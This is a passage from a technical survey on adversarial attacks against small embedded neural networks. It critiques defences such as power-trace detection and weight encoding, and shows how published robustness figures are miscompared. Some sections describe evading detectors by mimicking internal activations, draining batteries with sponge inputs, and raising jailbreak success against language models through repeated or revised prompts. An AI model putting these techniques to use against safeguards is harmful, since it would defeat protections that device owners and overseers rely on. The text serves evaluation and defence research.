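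With Feature Squeezing, the person detector's clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 96.6%, and after PGD training its accuracy was higher under the L∞ Square Attack (88.0%) than without any attack. The most likely explanation is that the accuracies in each pair were measured on different test images, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of the defence or the attack.

Costa and Pinto conclude that Feature Squeezing can run on a microcontroller that has a signal processor or floating-point unit. They think its overhead is probably insignificant but didn't measure its time or energy use. A 3 × 3 median filter needs about 19 comparisons per value, or roughly 58,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is little work compared with the network's convolutions. The original method also detects attacks by comparing the model's outputs on the filtered and unfiltered images, which requires a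 second inference and roughly doubles the time and energy.

### Robust training with three-valued weights

Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that one training process can make a network both small and robust. Their method rounds weights to one of three values. It starts with some of the weights, favouring those with small rounding errors, and gradually rounds more until the whole network may be ternary. Weights that have not yet been rounded can adjust to the errors along the way.

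They attribute the robustness partly to Jacobian regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (slope of each output with respect to each input)²

If a class score has a slope of 20, changing an input value by 0.01 changes the score by about 0.2. Halving the slope halves that effect. All training by backpropagation, including that of ordinary float models, passes each layer's slopes backwards, but this does not penalize large slopes. Zakariyya and colleagues claim that QKeras, the software they used, automatically applies a layer-by-layer version of the penalty on large slopes because it passes slopes backwards. This step of their argument therefore doesn't explain why ternary training would make a model more robust.

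The experiments are more useful than the theory. Zakariyya's team tested their model on CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands, using FGSM, PGD and C&W as full-access attacks and ZOO, Square and Boundary as attacks without access to the weights. They report that it did better on average than Quanos, an earlier quantization method, under the full-access attacks, and better than MLPerf Tiny's keyword-spotting network under the others. None of these attacks is designed around this defence. An adaptive test would use PGD with the straight-through estimator and the rescaled logits that broke Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks.

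The reported memory footprint is 410 KB, more than four times that of the 8-bit ResNet in MLPerf Tiny. The model would fit in 512 KB of flash with about 100 KB left for the rest of the firmware, but not in 256 KB. The footprint also depends on the runtime. A ternary weight needs two bits, but a runtime that handles only 8-bit weights would store each one in a full byte, taking four times the space.

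### Detecting attacks from the power supply

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects attacks from the chip's power use, without looking at the image or the weights. It relies on the idea that attacked inputs produce unusual activations, which slightly change how much power the chip uses. The device's owner puts a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it while the network's last layer runs.

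The owner first records traces for about 100 normal inputs per class, keeps one trace from each class as a template, and calculates how strongly the others in that class correlate with it. In operation, the detector correlates each new trace with the template for the predicted class. It raises the alarm if the probability of a normal input producing such a result is below 1 in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tested image and speech models on two microcontrollers, using inputs attacked with FGSM, PGD and C&W. They report 40 missed attacks and no false alarms in 318,400 tests. Their detection rate of 99.984% implies that about 250,000 tests used attacked inputs and roughly 68,000 used normal ones.

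Anyone who wants to reproduce this needs to know exactly how the detector calculates the probability. The published formula is:

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n)

If n is 100, the number of normal traces, a new trace counts as an attack when it lies more than 0.47 standard deviations from the average, and about 64% of normal inputs would be misclassified as attacks. If n is 1, for the single new trace, the limit is 4.7 standard deviations, which fits the reported results much better.

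#### An attacker who knows the detector

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold. The attacker starts with a strong change to the input and weakens it until the detector no longer flags it. In 500 runs for each attack method, no final input both fooled the model and avoided detection. But the runs used one representative image from each of two datasets, and the attacker only made the change smaller, without searching for a change of the same size that the detector would not flag.

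A stronger attack would make the activations in the last layers resemble those of a real image from the wrong class. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao et al., 2015) showed that an almost unchanged image can closely match another image's internal activations. AdvScan measures only the last layer, so if the activations there are nearly the same as for a normal image, the power trace should look nearly normal too. Until someone tests this attack, the 99.984% figure applies only to attacks that don't try to evade the detector.

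#### Cost on the chip

Running the detector on the microcontroller increases the total time from 0.96 milliseconds for inference alone to 2.6 milliseconds. The 0.96 figure can't be for a full CIFAR-10 network, which took 127 to 244 milliseconds on similar chips in Huckelberry and colleagues' tests. For a network of that size, the extra 1.64 milliseconds would add about 1%. Sending the trace to a second chip instead brings the total to 12.6 milliseconds over a fast serial link (SPI) or 871 milliseconds over a slow one (UART), during which a camera at 30 frames a second delivers 26 frames.

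Memory is a tighter limit. Each trace takes 10 kB of RAM, about a fifth of the smaller test chip's total. Ten full-length templates would take another 100 kB of flash, roughly as much as the ResNet itself. The templates also work for only one combination of model and hardware, so the owner has to record new ones after a model update or as the chip ages. Paul and Zuzak report time and memory but not energy.

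It is also unclear whether the detector catches attacks as well with the on-chip converter as with the external one, because the published results are broken down by board but not by converter. The detector filters the signal around 26.25 MHz. The external converter takes 105 million samples a second, but the one on the smaller chip takes 5.14 million, so it can directly represent signals only up to 2.57 MHz.

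### What false alarms mean for an always-on device

A camera that runs its model 30 times a second makes 2,592,000 decisions a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise 25,920 false alarms a day. Even a sensor that runs its model once a second would raise 864.

Attacks are rare, so nearly all of these alarms would be false:

share of alarms that are real = a × d / (a × d + b × f)

Here a and b are the numbers of attacked and normal inputs, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-alarm rate. If an attacker alters 100 frames in a day and the detector catches 99% of them, only 0.4% of that day's alarms are real.

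AdvScan raised no false alarms in about 68,000 normal inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.0044% (at 95% confidence), or up to 114 false alarms a day at 30 frames a second. The rate in normal use may be even higher, because a battery losing charge or a cold night can also change the power trace. The tester should therefore run the device in normal use for several days and report false alarms per day. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same error.

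### Encoding weights against bit flips

DeepNcode, which Velčický, Breier and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects the stored weights instead of the input. It replaces each weight with a longer codeword. Valid codewords differ from each other in several bits, so flipping one or two bits usually produces an invalid word, which the device can detect. If any two valid codewords differ in at least four bits, for example, an attacker has to flip at least four to change a weight undetected.

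Velčický and colleagues report that the protection margin against three known bit-flip attacks rose by up to 7.6 times for 4-bit networks and 12.4 times for 8-bit ones. The method needs no retraining and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The three attacks are older than the code and were designed for unprotected weights. An adaptive attacker would search for the most damaging changes from one valid codeword to another, using only the bits that a laser or another physical method can reach. They might also flip bits after the device decodes the weight, or make the device skip the instruction that checks it.

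The defence increases memory use by at least 50%. That would raise the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 96 to 144 KB, which fits on many boards. The person detector would grow from 325 to about 488 KB and nearly fill a 512 KB flash memory. Velčický and colleagues describe the added running time as negligible, but a convolution may read the same weight thousands of times, so a tester should time the defence with the product's own kernels. The tester should also check what the device does after detecting an error, because if it shuts down, an attacker can disable it with a single detectable bit flip.

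### Attacks on battery life and response time

An attacker can also slow the device or drain its battery while leaving its answer correct. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues called inputs that do this *Sponge Examples* (2020). Across language and vision models, they report that energy use increased by a factor of 10 to 200. Language models are much more exposed because the input affects how many tokens the model processes and generates. An image classifier's input and output sizes are fixed, so the attack can only increase the number of non-zero activations. This uses more energy on hardware that skips multiplications by zero, but the effect is much smaller.

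Early-exit networks are easier targets. They have extra outputs partway through and stop as soon as one is confident enough. If 80% of inputs exit after 10 milliseconds and the rest take 50, the average is 18 milliseconds, but an attacker who keeps the early outputs uncertain raises it to 50. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues found that such attacks removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. In a typical set-up that splits the network between a small device and a server, the attacks increased latency by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Ordinary adversarial training gave only limited protection.

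Most models on microcontrollers are less exposed because they run the same operations in the same order for every input. Their kernels usually don't skip multiplications by zero, so inference time hardly changes. Power use varies slightly with the data, but not enough to drain a battery quickly.

The code around the network may still do more work for some inputs. An object detector, for example, sorts through more candidate boxes when an attacker makes it see many objects. Wake-ups can use far more energy. Suppose a wake-word detector uses 1 milliwatt and switches on a processor that uses 500 milliwatts for three seconds. An attacker who triggers it every ten seconds raises average power from about 1 to 151 milliwatts, so a 10 watt-hour battery that would have lasted more than a year lasts less than three days. A power test should therefore include inputs that trigger the wake-up as often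 as the firmware allows.

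## Why published robustness figures are hard to compare

Papers on embedded AI often compare a new attack with older ones by copying accuracy figures from earlier studies. The resulting table combines experiments with different models, limits and test images, although it looks like a single experiment. Huckelberry and colleagues published such a table, with their surrogate attack beside results from Costa and Pinto. They concluded that their attack outperforms every score-based attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model by more than 20 percentage points.

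### One table from two experiments

| | Surrogate attack with PGD | Square Attack, L∞ | Square Attack, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Huckelberry and colleagues | Costa and Pinto | Costa and Pinto |
| What the attacker sees | Final decision | Class scores | Class scores |
| Limit on the change | 8/255, or 0.031, in L∞ | 0.015 in L∞ | 1 in L2 |
| L∞ change as published | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
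| How they chose the limit | Common benchmark value | Tuned on the float model | Tuned on the float model |
| 8-bit accuracy before | 85.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 8-bit accuracy after | 38.0% | 82.3% | 67.8% |

The surrogate attack could change each colour value about twice as much as the L∞ Square Attack, whose limit was 0.015. The published L∞ values give a ratio of three because the Square Attack's figure, 0.01, is a rounded average over all images.

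Whether the L2 Square Attack makes the larger change depends on the norm used to measure it. Its change is much larger in L∞, at 0.22 against 0.03. In L2, however, it was limited to 1, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.7.

Some of Costa and Pinto's averages also don't fit their stated limits. On the 8-bit person detector, the L2 Square Attack had a limit of 2, but the average change was 3.64. An average can't exceed a limit that every image obeys, so either the settings or the measurements differ from the description. This matters because Huckelberry and colleagues concede that Square did better than their own attack on this detector, with a drop of 26.4 points against 12.7.

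The surrogate attack benefits from a larger L∞ limit but is at a disadvantage because it has access only to the final decision. Adjusting the published figures cannot correct for both differences, so comparing the attacks would require rerunning both with the same limit.

Huckelberry and colleagues state that the two studies used the same models, but the clean accuracies suggest that only the architectures were the same. The 8-bit person detectors scored 86.1% and 91.0%, and the choice of 1,000 test images can't explain a gap that large. The CIFAR-10 gap, 85.3% against 87.5%, could be due to chance. Huckelberry and colleagues also give 84.3% for their 8-bit CIFAR-10 model in one table and 85.3% in another, probably because they used different sets of images.

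Costa and Pinto tuned their attack settings on the float model and reused them on the 8-bit model. They considered tuning for each number format separately but decided against it because of the extra work. The tuning was meant to push the float model's accuracy below random guessing, but only two of the five direct attacks on CIFAR-10 did so. Separate tuning might have given the 8-bit model a wider search interval in ZOO or more iterations in Square, so the difference in measured robustness between the formats reflects the choice of settings as well as the models.

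The comparison also depends on which results are included. Huckelberry and colleagues included only Costa and Pinto's direct attacks on the 8-bit model, but Costa and Pinto also tested that model with images prepared on the float model. Square L∞ images prepared this way lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 57.6 points, with half the perturbation limit of the surrogate attack, and ZOO images lowered it by 47.9. If the table had included these results, Huckelberry and colleagues' 47.3 points would have ranked third among these attacks. Including them wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because the attacker needs to query the float model for scores, which an attacker with only the device can't do.

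### Is the attack specific to quantized models?

Huckelberry and colleagues call their attack specific to quantized hardware. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the 8-bit and float models lost under each attack.

| Task and attack | 8-bit model | Float model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, surrogate with PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, surrogate with FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 | +1.6 |
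| Visual Wake Words, surrogate with FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 | +1.7 |
| Visual Wake Words, surrogate with PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 | −1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Square L2 | 19.7 | 41.0 | −21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 | −63.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Square L∞ | 5.2 | 82.2 | −77.0 |

The surrogate attack worked about equally well on the float and 8-bit models, while the score-based attacks did much less damage to the 8-bit model. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate attack with PGD therefore ranks first among these attacks on the 8-bit model but only third on the float model.

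Huckelberry and colleagues explain that the surrogate isn't quantized, so the attack avoids the rounding that disrupts direct attacks, an advantage that disappears on a float target. This plausibly explains the change in ranking. It shows that the other attacks are poorly suited to 8-bit models, but not that the 8-bit model has a weakness the float model lacks. Elsewhere they write that the images transfer "equally well" to both models, which fits their data better.

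### How much of the gap could be chance

After the PGD attack, the 8-bit model classified 380 of 1,000 images correctly and the float model 402. Another 1,000 images would have given slightly different counts. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 38.0% ± 3.0 points and 40.2% ± 3.0 points. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of images, the 2.2-point difference would have an uncertainty of ±4.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The same calculation for the fall in accuracy gives a difference of 2.7 ± 4.4 points.

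A paired test can be much more sensitive, because it compares the two models image by image. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them and drop out. Let b be the number of images that only the float model still classifies correctly, and c the number that only the 8-bit model does. McNemar's test then calculates:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

An absolute value of z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here b − c is 22, but b + c can't be calculated from the published accuracies. If the models' results differ on 60 images, split 41 to 19, z is 2.8 and the difference is significant. If they differ on 200, split 111 to 89, z is 1.6 and it isn't. With b − c at 22, the difference is significant only if b + c is about 126 or less.

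To test the fall in accuracy, the evaluator can run the same calculation on the images that both models classified correctly before the attack. Either way, the evaluator needs a record of each model's answer to each image.

Huckelberry and colleagues trained separate surrogates on the outputs of the 8-bit and float models, and one surrogate may have turned out better by chance. Even a significant result would therefore apply only to that pair of surrogates. They attribute the small differences on Visual Wake Words to randomness in the attack. To separate this randomness from an effect of quantization, they would need to train several surrogates for each target and compare the averages.

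Testing more images would also help. Without pairing, a test needs about 7,700 images per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.2 points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and running 7,700 of them takes between 4 and 31 minutes on the three boards.

Some published rankings are based on too few test images to support them. Costa and Pinto report a slight advantage for Sinkhorn adversarial training over PGD adversarial training. Against C&W-L∞, their 8-bit CIFAR-10 models scored 19.0% and 18.0% respectively. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies they report for these two defences against this attack are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that they used 200 test images. With 200 images, a score of 18% has a margin of error of more than 5 points.

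### Zero success on the person detector

The Boundary Attack and GeoDA did not reduce the person detector's accuracy, even in its floating-point version. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this to the detector's simple decision boundary and describe their own attack as the only effective one when the device returns only a label.

GeoDA treats the boundary as flat, so a simpler boundary should make the attack easier. The result is even harder to explain for the Boundary Attack, which needs only a starting image that the model classifies differently from the original. If the detector labels one image of random noise "no person", that image is a valid starting point for every photograph of a person that the detector recognizes. Even if the attack never got closer to any of the photographs, it would still have an image labeled "no person" for each one.

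A working attack should always succeed when there is no limit on how much it can change the input. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks this way, treating any failure as a sign that the attack wasn't working properly. One version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which needs a misclassified starting point, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images in this test.

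Costa and Pinto write that the zeros mean the attacks failed to produce adversarial examples, and they left both attacks out of their defence tests on this detector. Their interpretation is the better one, because other attacks reduced the same detector's accuracy to 2% or 3%. An evaluator could check it by starting the Boundary Attack from a real photograph of the other class. Until someone does, the zeros can't be used to judge how robust the detector is or whether the surrogate attack is the only option.

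### One result, several success rates

The PGD attack lowered the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a fall of 47.3 points. The attack's success rate is about 55% if only images first classified correctly count, or 62% if every wrong answer counts. Some papers instead report the share of all answers that changed. Here that share could be anywhere from 47.3% to 62.0%, because the attack may also have changed the model's answers on some of the 147 images it already got wrong, replacing one wrong answer with another.

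*AttackBench* counts wrong answers among all images, including those the model misclassifies without an attack, so its success rate is 100% minus robust accuracy. An attack that returns every image unchanged would have a 14.7% success rate on the 8-bit model. This does not bias comparisons between attacks on one model, because every attack's rate includes the same 14.7 points. But it makes the less accurate model look easier to attack when two models have different clean accuracies.

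Two models can rank differently depending on whether robustness is measured by accuracy loss or by attack success rate. Suppose an attack reduces one model's accuracy from 95% to 55% and another's from 60% to 30%. The first model loses more accuracy, 40 points against 30, but the attack succeeds on only 42% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 50% for the second.

*TinyML has a Security Problem*, an undated project report by Saha, Pahwa and Ammar, defines adversarial accuracy as the share of predictions that stay the same under attack. One of its activity-recognition models has a test accuracy of 72% and an adversarial accuracy of 78%. The adversarial accuracy is higher because it includes wrong predictions that the attack did not change. If the attack corrected no errors, the model's robust accuracy in the usual sense could be from 50% to 72%.

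Shah and colleagues report "efficacy", which they describe as the share of flipped answers for digits and as a misclassification rate for gestures. Their gesture model misclassified 7.6% of its inputs without an attack, and the efficacy at the lowest attack strength was 12.2%. If the second figure is the total error rate, the attack added only about 4.5 points.

A success rate also applies to only one perturbation limit. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another. They prefer a curve that shows robust accuracy at every limit. The area under that curve summarizes an attack in one number, but it also depends on the model's clean accuracy, so it can't fairly rank models with different clean accuracies.

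### Small models and quantized models

Saha and colleagues conclude that tiny models are less robust than large ones, while Costa and Pinto conclude that 8-bit models are generally more robust than float models. The first finding is about model size and the second is about numerical precision, so they do not conflict, even though most models on microcontrollers are both tiny and 8-bit.

| | Smaller architecture | Lower precision |
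|---|---|---|
| Source | Saha and colleagues | Costa and Pinto |
| Comparison | 10 tiny models with 13 large ones | The same three models in float, 16-bit and 8-bit form |
| What else changes | Architecture, training and clean accuracy | Rounding, and how well each attack works |
| Measure | Unchanged predictions | Correct predictions |
| Finding | Tiny models 4.4% to 11.4% less robust to FGSM, and 1.0% to 10.9% to PGD | 8-bit models generally more robust |

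Replacing a large network with a tiny one might reduce robustness, and converting the tiny one to 8 bits might then seem to restore some of it. Neither study compares the large floating-point model with the tiny 8-bit one, and the two effects can't be added because the studies measure different things.

The evidence that size affects robustness is weak. The large image models had clean accuracies of 89.7% to 97.0%, and the tiny ones about 87%, so they differed in more than size. "Large" is also relative to the task. One of the large keyword spotters has 95,000 parameters, while two of the tiny image classifiers have more than 550,000. Saha and colleagues found no significant relation between size and robustness across tasks, only a difference in the averages within each task. The attacker they describe doesn't know the model and can't query it, but FGSM and PGD need full access.

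The apparent effect of precision on robustness may be mostly due to weak attacks. Masked scores explain many of the high 8-bit accuracies, and the surrogate attack left the 8-bit and float models within about 2 points of each other. The safest conclusion is that 8-bit conversion hasn't been shown to protect a small classifier against an effective attack.

Shah and colleagues add a third claim, that model size and hardware make little difference to the risk. In their main comparison, they ran the same models on a PC and on small devices, which supports the claim about hardware but doesn't test the effect of model size.

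### Same name, different attack

Two papers can both report a DeepFool or C&W result but have run very different attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues measured how much the implementation affects the result. They ran 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. They kept the best image each attack found, because many implementations return only the last one.

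They combined the results by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack had found. This serves as an estimate of the best possible attack. The score of a single attack on one model is:

optimality = (a₀ × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a₀ × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here a₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best combination leaves no correct answers. For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1 step for one image and 3 for the other. The best curve stays at 100% up to 1 step and at 50% up to 3, so its area is 2. An attack that needs 2 and 3 steps has an area of 2.5, so its optimality is (3 − 2.5)/(3 − 2), or 50%. The figures below are averages over the models for each dataset. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and AdvLib and Foolbox are other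 attack libraries.

| Attack and measure | Dataset | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| APGD, L∞ | CIFAR-10 | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| EAD, L1 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 70% | ART, 53.3% |
| DeepFool, L2 | CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 40.6% | ART, 32.3% |
| APGD, L2 | ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
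| APGD, L∞ | ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

A reimplementation of an attack sometimes outperforms the original code. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version of APGD scored more than 50 points higher than the original, and the two versions used different loss functions by default.

Some of the gaps come from how each implementation divides its 2,000 passes. ART's version of EAD made about five backward passes for each forward pass, while Foolbox's made one, so ART's completed far fewer steps before reaching the limit. The difference would be smaller with no limit on passes.

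Costa and Pinto took most of their attacks from ART, including DeepFool, which they used to measure the smallest distance from an image to the decision boundary. In *AttackBench*, the ART and Foolbox versions of DeepFool were both among the five worst L2 results on CIFAR-10. The distances they find can be much larger than necessary, so Costa and Pinto's values may be too high. But four of the five CIFAR-10 models in *AttackBench* had defences, and DeepFool may come closer to the best result on undefended models. None of the tests used an 8-bit integer model, so the rankings may not apply to microcontrollers.

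Attack settings can differ as widely as code. Most versions of C&W run for 10,000 steps by default, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues had to cut to fit their budget. Costa and Pinto ran C&W-L2 with 10 iterations in each of 10 searches. This reduced the accuracy of their undefended float models to 0.1% or less, but such a short run might be much too weak against a defended model.

### Averages that include failures

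Many papers report the average change an attack made to images. If the average includes failed attempts that left the image unchanged, a failing attack seems to need only tiny changes. The clearest case is ZOO on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, where the average L2 change is 0.00 because the attack changed no images.

Attacks that partly fail are harder to spot. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ Square Attack left the float model with 6.1% accuracy and the 8-bit model with 82.3%. But it changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.65 for the float model and 0.36 for the 8-bit model, and these distances alone would wrongly suggest that the 8-bit model is easier to fool. The attack changed 99% of the colour values in an average image for the float model but only 37% for the 8-bit model. It probably left many of the 8-bit model's images untouched because the rounded scores didn't show any improvement.

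The median is safer if each failure counts as an infinite distance, because it then gives the distance limit at which half of the attempts succeed. ZOO's median on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model would be infinite, which correctly shows that the attack failed.

### The best of several runs

Evaluators can run an attack with a random start several times and keep the best result for each image. This is legitimate when searching for the worst case, but it makes a comparison unfair if one attack gets twenty runs and another gets one. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, using twenty random starts instead of one reduced a binary ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 27.0% to 17.9%.

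Extra starts can also make an attack look worse. ART's APGD uses five starts by default, while the original uses one. *AttackBench* searches for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before it could try smaller limits. This was a main cause of the fall in L1 optimality from 90.9% to 26%. At a fixed limit with no cap on passes, keeping the best of five starts should do at least as well as using only the first.

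Iteration counts are hard to compare across attacks because some attacks need one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others repeat the search for several settings. The number of passes is therefore a better measure of effort for attacks on a simulated model, and the number of queries is better for attacks on a device.

### Datasets that are too easy

Handwritten digits are a popular test for small boards because a tiny network can classify them accurately. Shah and colleagues' digit classifier was 99.3% accurate, and an FGSM attack with full access to the model and a strength of 0.03 changed only 4.3% of its answers. Huckelberry and colleagues used FGSM with almost the same limit on CIFAR-10 and lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 35.3 percentage points, even though they had to craft the attack on a surrogate model.

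The digit model isn't necessarily better protected. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, so changing each by 3% of the full range hardly affects the shape of a digit. At a strength of 0.1, the same attack changed 24.5% of the answers. A defence that keeps 95% accuracy on digits at 8/255 may have added almost nothing, because the undefended model does about as well. Comparing the two accuracies at the same limit shows how much the defence contributed.

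### Judges and repeated tries for language models

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a language model's reply counts as harmful. This judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model. If s is the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, then:

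reported success rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a phone's model gives real help with 10 of 200 harmful requests, a true attack success rate of 5%. A simple judge counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. If 38 of the other 190 replies are vague or garbled but contain no refusal phrase, the judge counts 48 successes, or 24%. A stricter judge might catch eight of the ten harmful replies and wrongly flag two others. Its rate would be 5%, which is correct only because the two misses and two false positives cancel out.

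Counting garbled replies as successful attacks can distort a comparison between a full-precision model and its 4-bit version. Suppose both give real help with 10 of the 200 requests, but the full-precision model also produces 4 garbled replies and the 4-bit model 24. Using the phrase list would give attack success rates of 7% and 17%. An evaluator might conclude that quantization had weakened the refusals, when it had only increased the number of garbled replies.

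The number of tries per request matters at least as much. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success on every request, an attacker who gets ten tries will succeed on about 40% of requests. But if the model always answers the same 5% of requests and always refuses the rest, ten tries still give 5%. The success rate for one try is 5% in both cases, so the evaluator has to run all ten tries to measure the ten-try rate.

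An attacker can also revise the prompt after each refusal, which may make later attempts more effective. This is one likely reason the attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues succeeded far more often than the papers that introduced the defences had reported.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, then with 100 tries per request it would report at least one success on 63% of requests, even if the model never gave any harmful help. The evaluator therefore needs to check flagged replies by hand, especially when one success in many tries is enough to count the request as broken.

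## Reproducible benchmarks and what a report should state

A benchmark makes results from different laboratories comparable by fixing the test conditions in advance. For embedded AI, those conditions include the chip and its firmware as well as the model, the data and the attack. No benchmark described here fixes all of them, so comparisons still depend on how much each team reports.

### What two laboratories need to share

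Laboratories running the same benchmark need the same integer model, because converting one float model twice can produce two different files. The benchmark should distribute the converted file with its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one bit does. The firmware also needs a hash, since it contains the kernels and the preprocessing. Some build tools write the date into the firmware, which gives every build a new hash. Distributing the finished firmware is therefore safer than distributing build instructions.

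The benchmark should list the index numbers of the images used for calibration, for training a surrogate, for choosing attack settings and for the final test. It should also include the attack code with its settings and random seed. Even then, results may differ between runs, because a graphics card may add floating-point numbers in a different order each time and the small differences can grow over many attack steps.

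Distributing the attacked images avoids this problem, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images take up only about 3 MB. A second laboratory can replay them on the same firmware and board and should get the same decision on every image. Rerunning the attack from its code is a broader test, but its result will match the original only within statistical error. Replaying old images is a weak test of a different model's robustness to the Boundary Attack, because the attack chooses each query based on that model's previous answer.

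The attack budget, the board and its clock speed also have to be the same, as do the points where the input enters, where timing starts and stops, and where the tester reads the answer. For example, the camera in Huckelberry and colleagues' study can send colours in a 16-bit format with only 32 levels each of red and blue. Neighbouring levels are about 8/255 apart, so an attack limited to 8/255 could move a red value by one level at most. An attack that enters after the firmware has expanded the colours to 8 bits per channel can make much finer changes.

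### MLPerf Tiny

MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark by Banbury and colleagues, standardizes much of what happens on the device. It has two divisions. In the closed division, all submitters use the same trained model, test data and quality target. They may quantize the model with a supplied calibration set but may not retrain it. In the open division, they may change the model and its training and need not reach the quality target, but they must document every change.

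A host computer sends inputs to the board over a serial link and takes up to three measurements:

- For latency, the board repeats inference on one input for at least ten seconds and at least ten times. The host does this five times and reports the median number of inferences per second.
- For accuracy, the board classifies each test input once.
- For energy, which is optional, the host repeats the latency test while a monitor supplies and measures the board's power. The result is the median energy per inference.

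MLPerf submitters publish their code, and the other submitters and a review committee check the results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* prohibit comparisons between MLPerf results and figures from outside the benchmark. Anyone comparing two MLPerf results must also point out differences in version and division. A similar rule for security papers would prohibit tables that put results copied from other papers beside new ones.

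The September 2025 round had 70 results from four submitters: Qualcomm, STMicroelectronics, Syntiant and Kai Jiang. According to MLCommons, 27 of the results included power measurements. The working group's *MLPerf Tiny* page lists no later results. Although the benchmark is carefully specified, MLCommons gives the limit on missed wake words as eight in its results summary and seven in its explanation of version 1.3, so whether a device that misses eight of the 50 words passes depends on which limit is applied.

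MLPerf Tiny doesn't measure security. It includes no attacks on inputs or weights and no test for leakage, so a device could rank first for speed even if it misclassified every attacked image.

In the closed division, MLCommons requires only that a submitted model be mathematically equivalent to the reference, and submitters choose their own quantization, compiler and kernels. Two submissions can therefore run different integer models and respond differently to the same attacked image. This freedom makes sense in a speed benchmark, which is partly meant to measure better software, but a security benchmark would have to control these differences. It could have one division with a fixed integer model file, for comparing attacks, and another with a fixed float model, for comparing converters and chips.

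MLPerf Tiny's test software would be a good starting point because it already has functions to load an input, run one inference and return the scores. A tester could send adversarial images in place of ordinary ones. However, the serial connection would slow down attacks that make many queries. At a common speed of 115,200 bits per second, sending a CIFAR-10 image takes about 0.27 seconds, eight times as long as a query on Huckelberry and colleagues' fastest board. Sending 50,000 images would take 3.7 hours.

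### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its standard attack is AutoAttack, which can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 in the main CIFAR-10 table. Anyone can download the listed models and repeat the test. If a stronger attack reduces a listed model's accuracy further, the ranking can include the lower figure.

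RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, models whose output varies at random, and models that run an optimization search while classifying an image. Each of these properties can make AutoAttack fail, so without the exclusions a poorly tested model could top the ranking.

An 8-bit integer model breaks the first rule because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester could submit a simulated version with a straight-through estimator, but the score would measure the simulation's robustness, not the firmware's. The leading models are also far too large for these devices. In 2024 the best CIFAR-10 entries kept roughly 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they had hundreds of millions of parameters, while the MLPerf Tiny model for the same task has fewer than 100,000.

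RobustBench can still help a maker choose a training method to try on a small network, but its results don't show how robust that network will be after quantization. An equivalent ranking for microcontrollers would need a standard attack that also works on integer models.

### The comparison of small accelerators

Millar and colleagues compared small neural accelerators and ordinary microcontrollers on speed, energy and memory. Their software converts one model into a version for each chip and generates the code to run it. To keep the versions alike, they used 8-bit numbers and only operations that all the accelerators support. One chip, for example, accepts two-dimensional convolutions only with 1 × 1 or 3 × 3 kernels. They ran the processors at 100 MHz, except on one board whose clock they couldn't set. For that board they scaled the measured time, which assumes that memory speeds up along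 with the processor.

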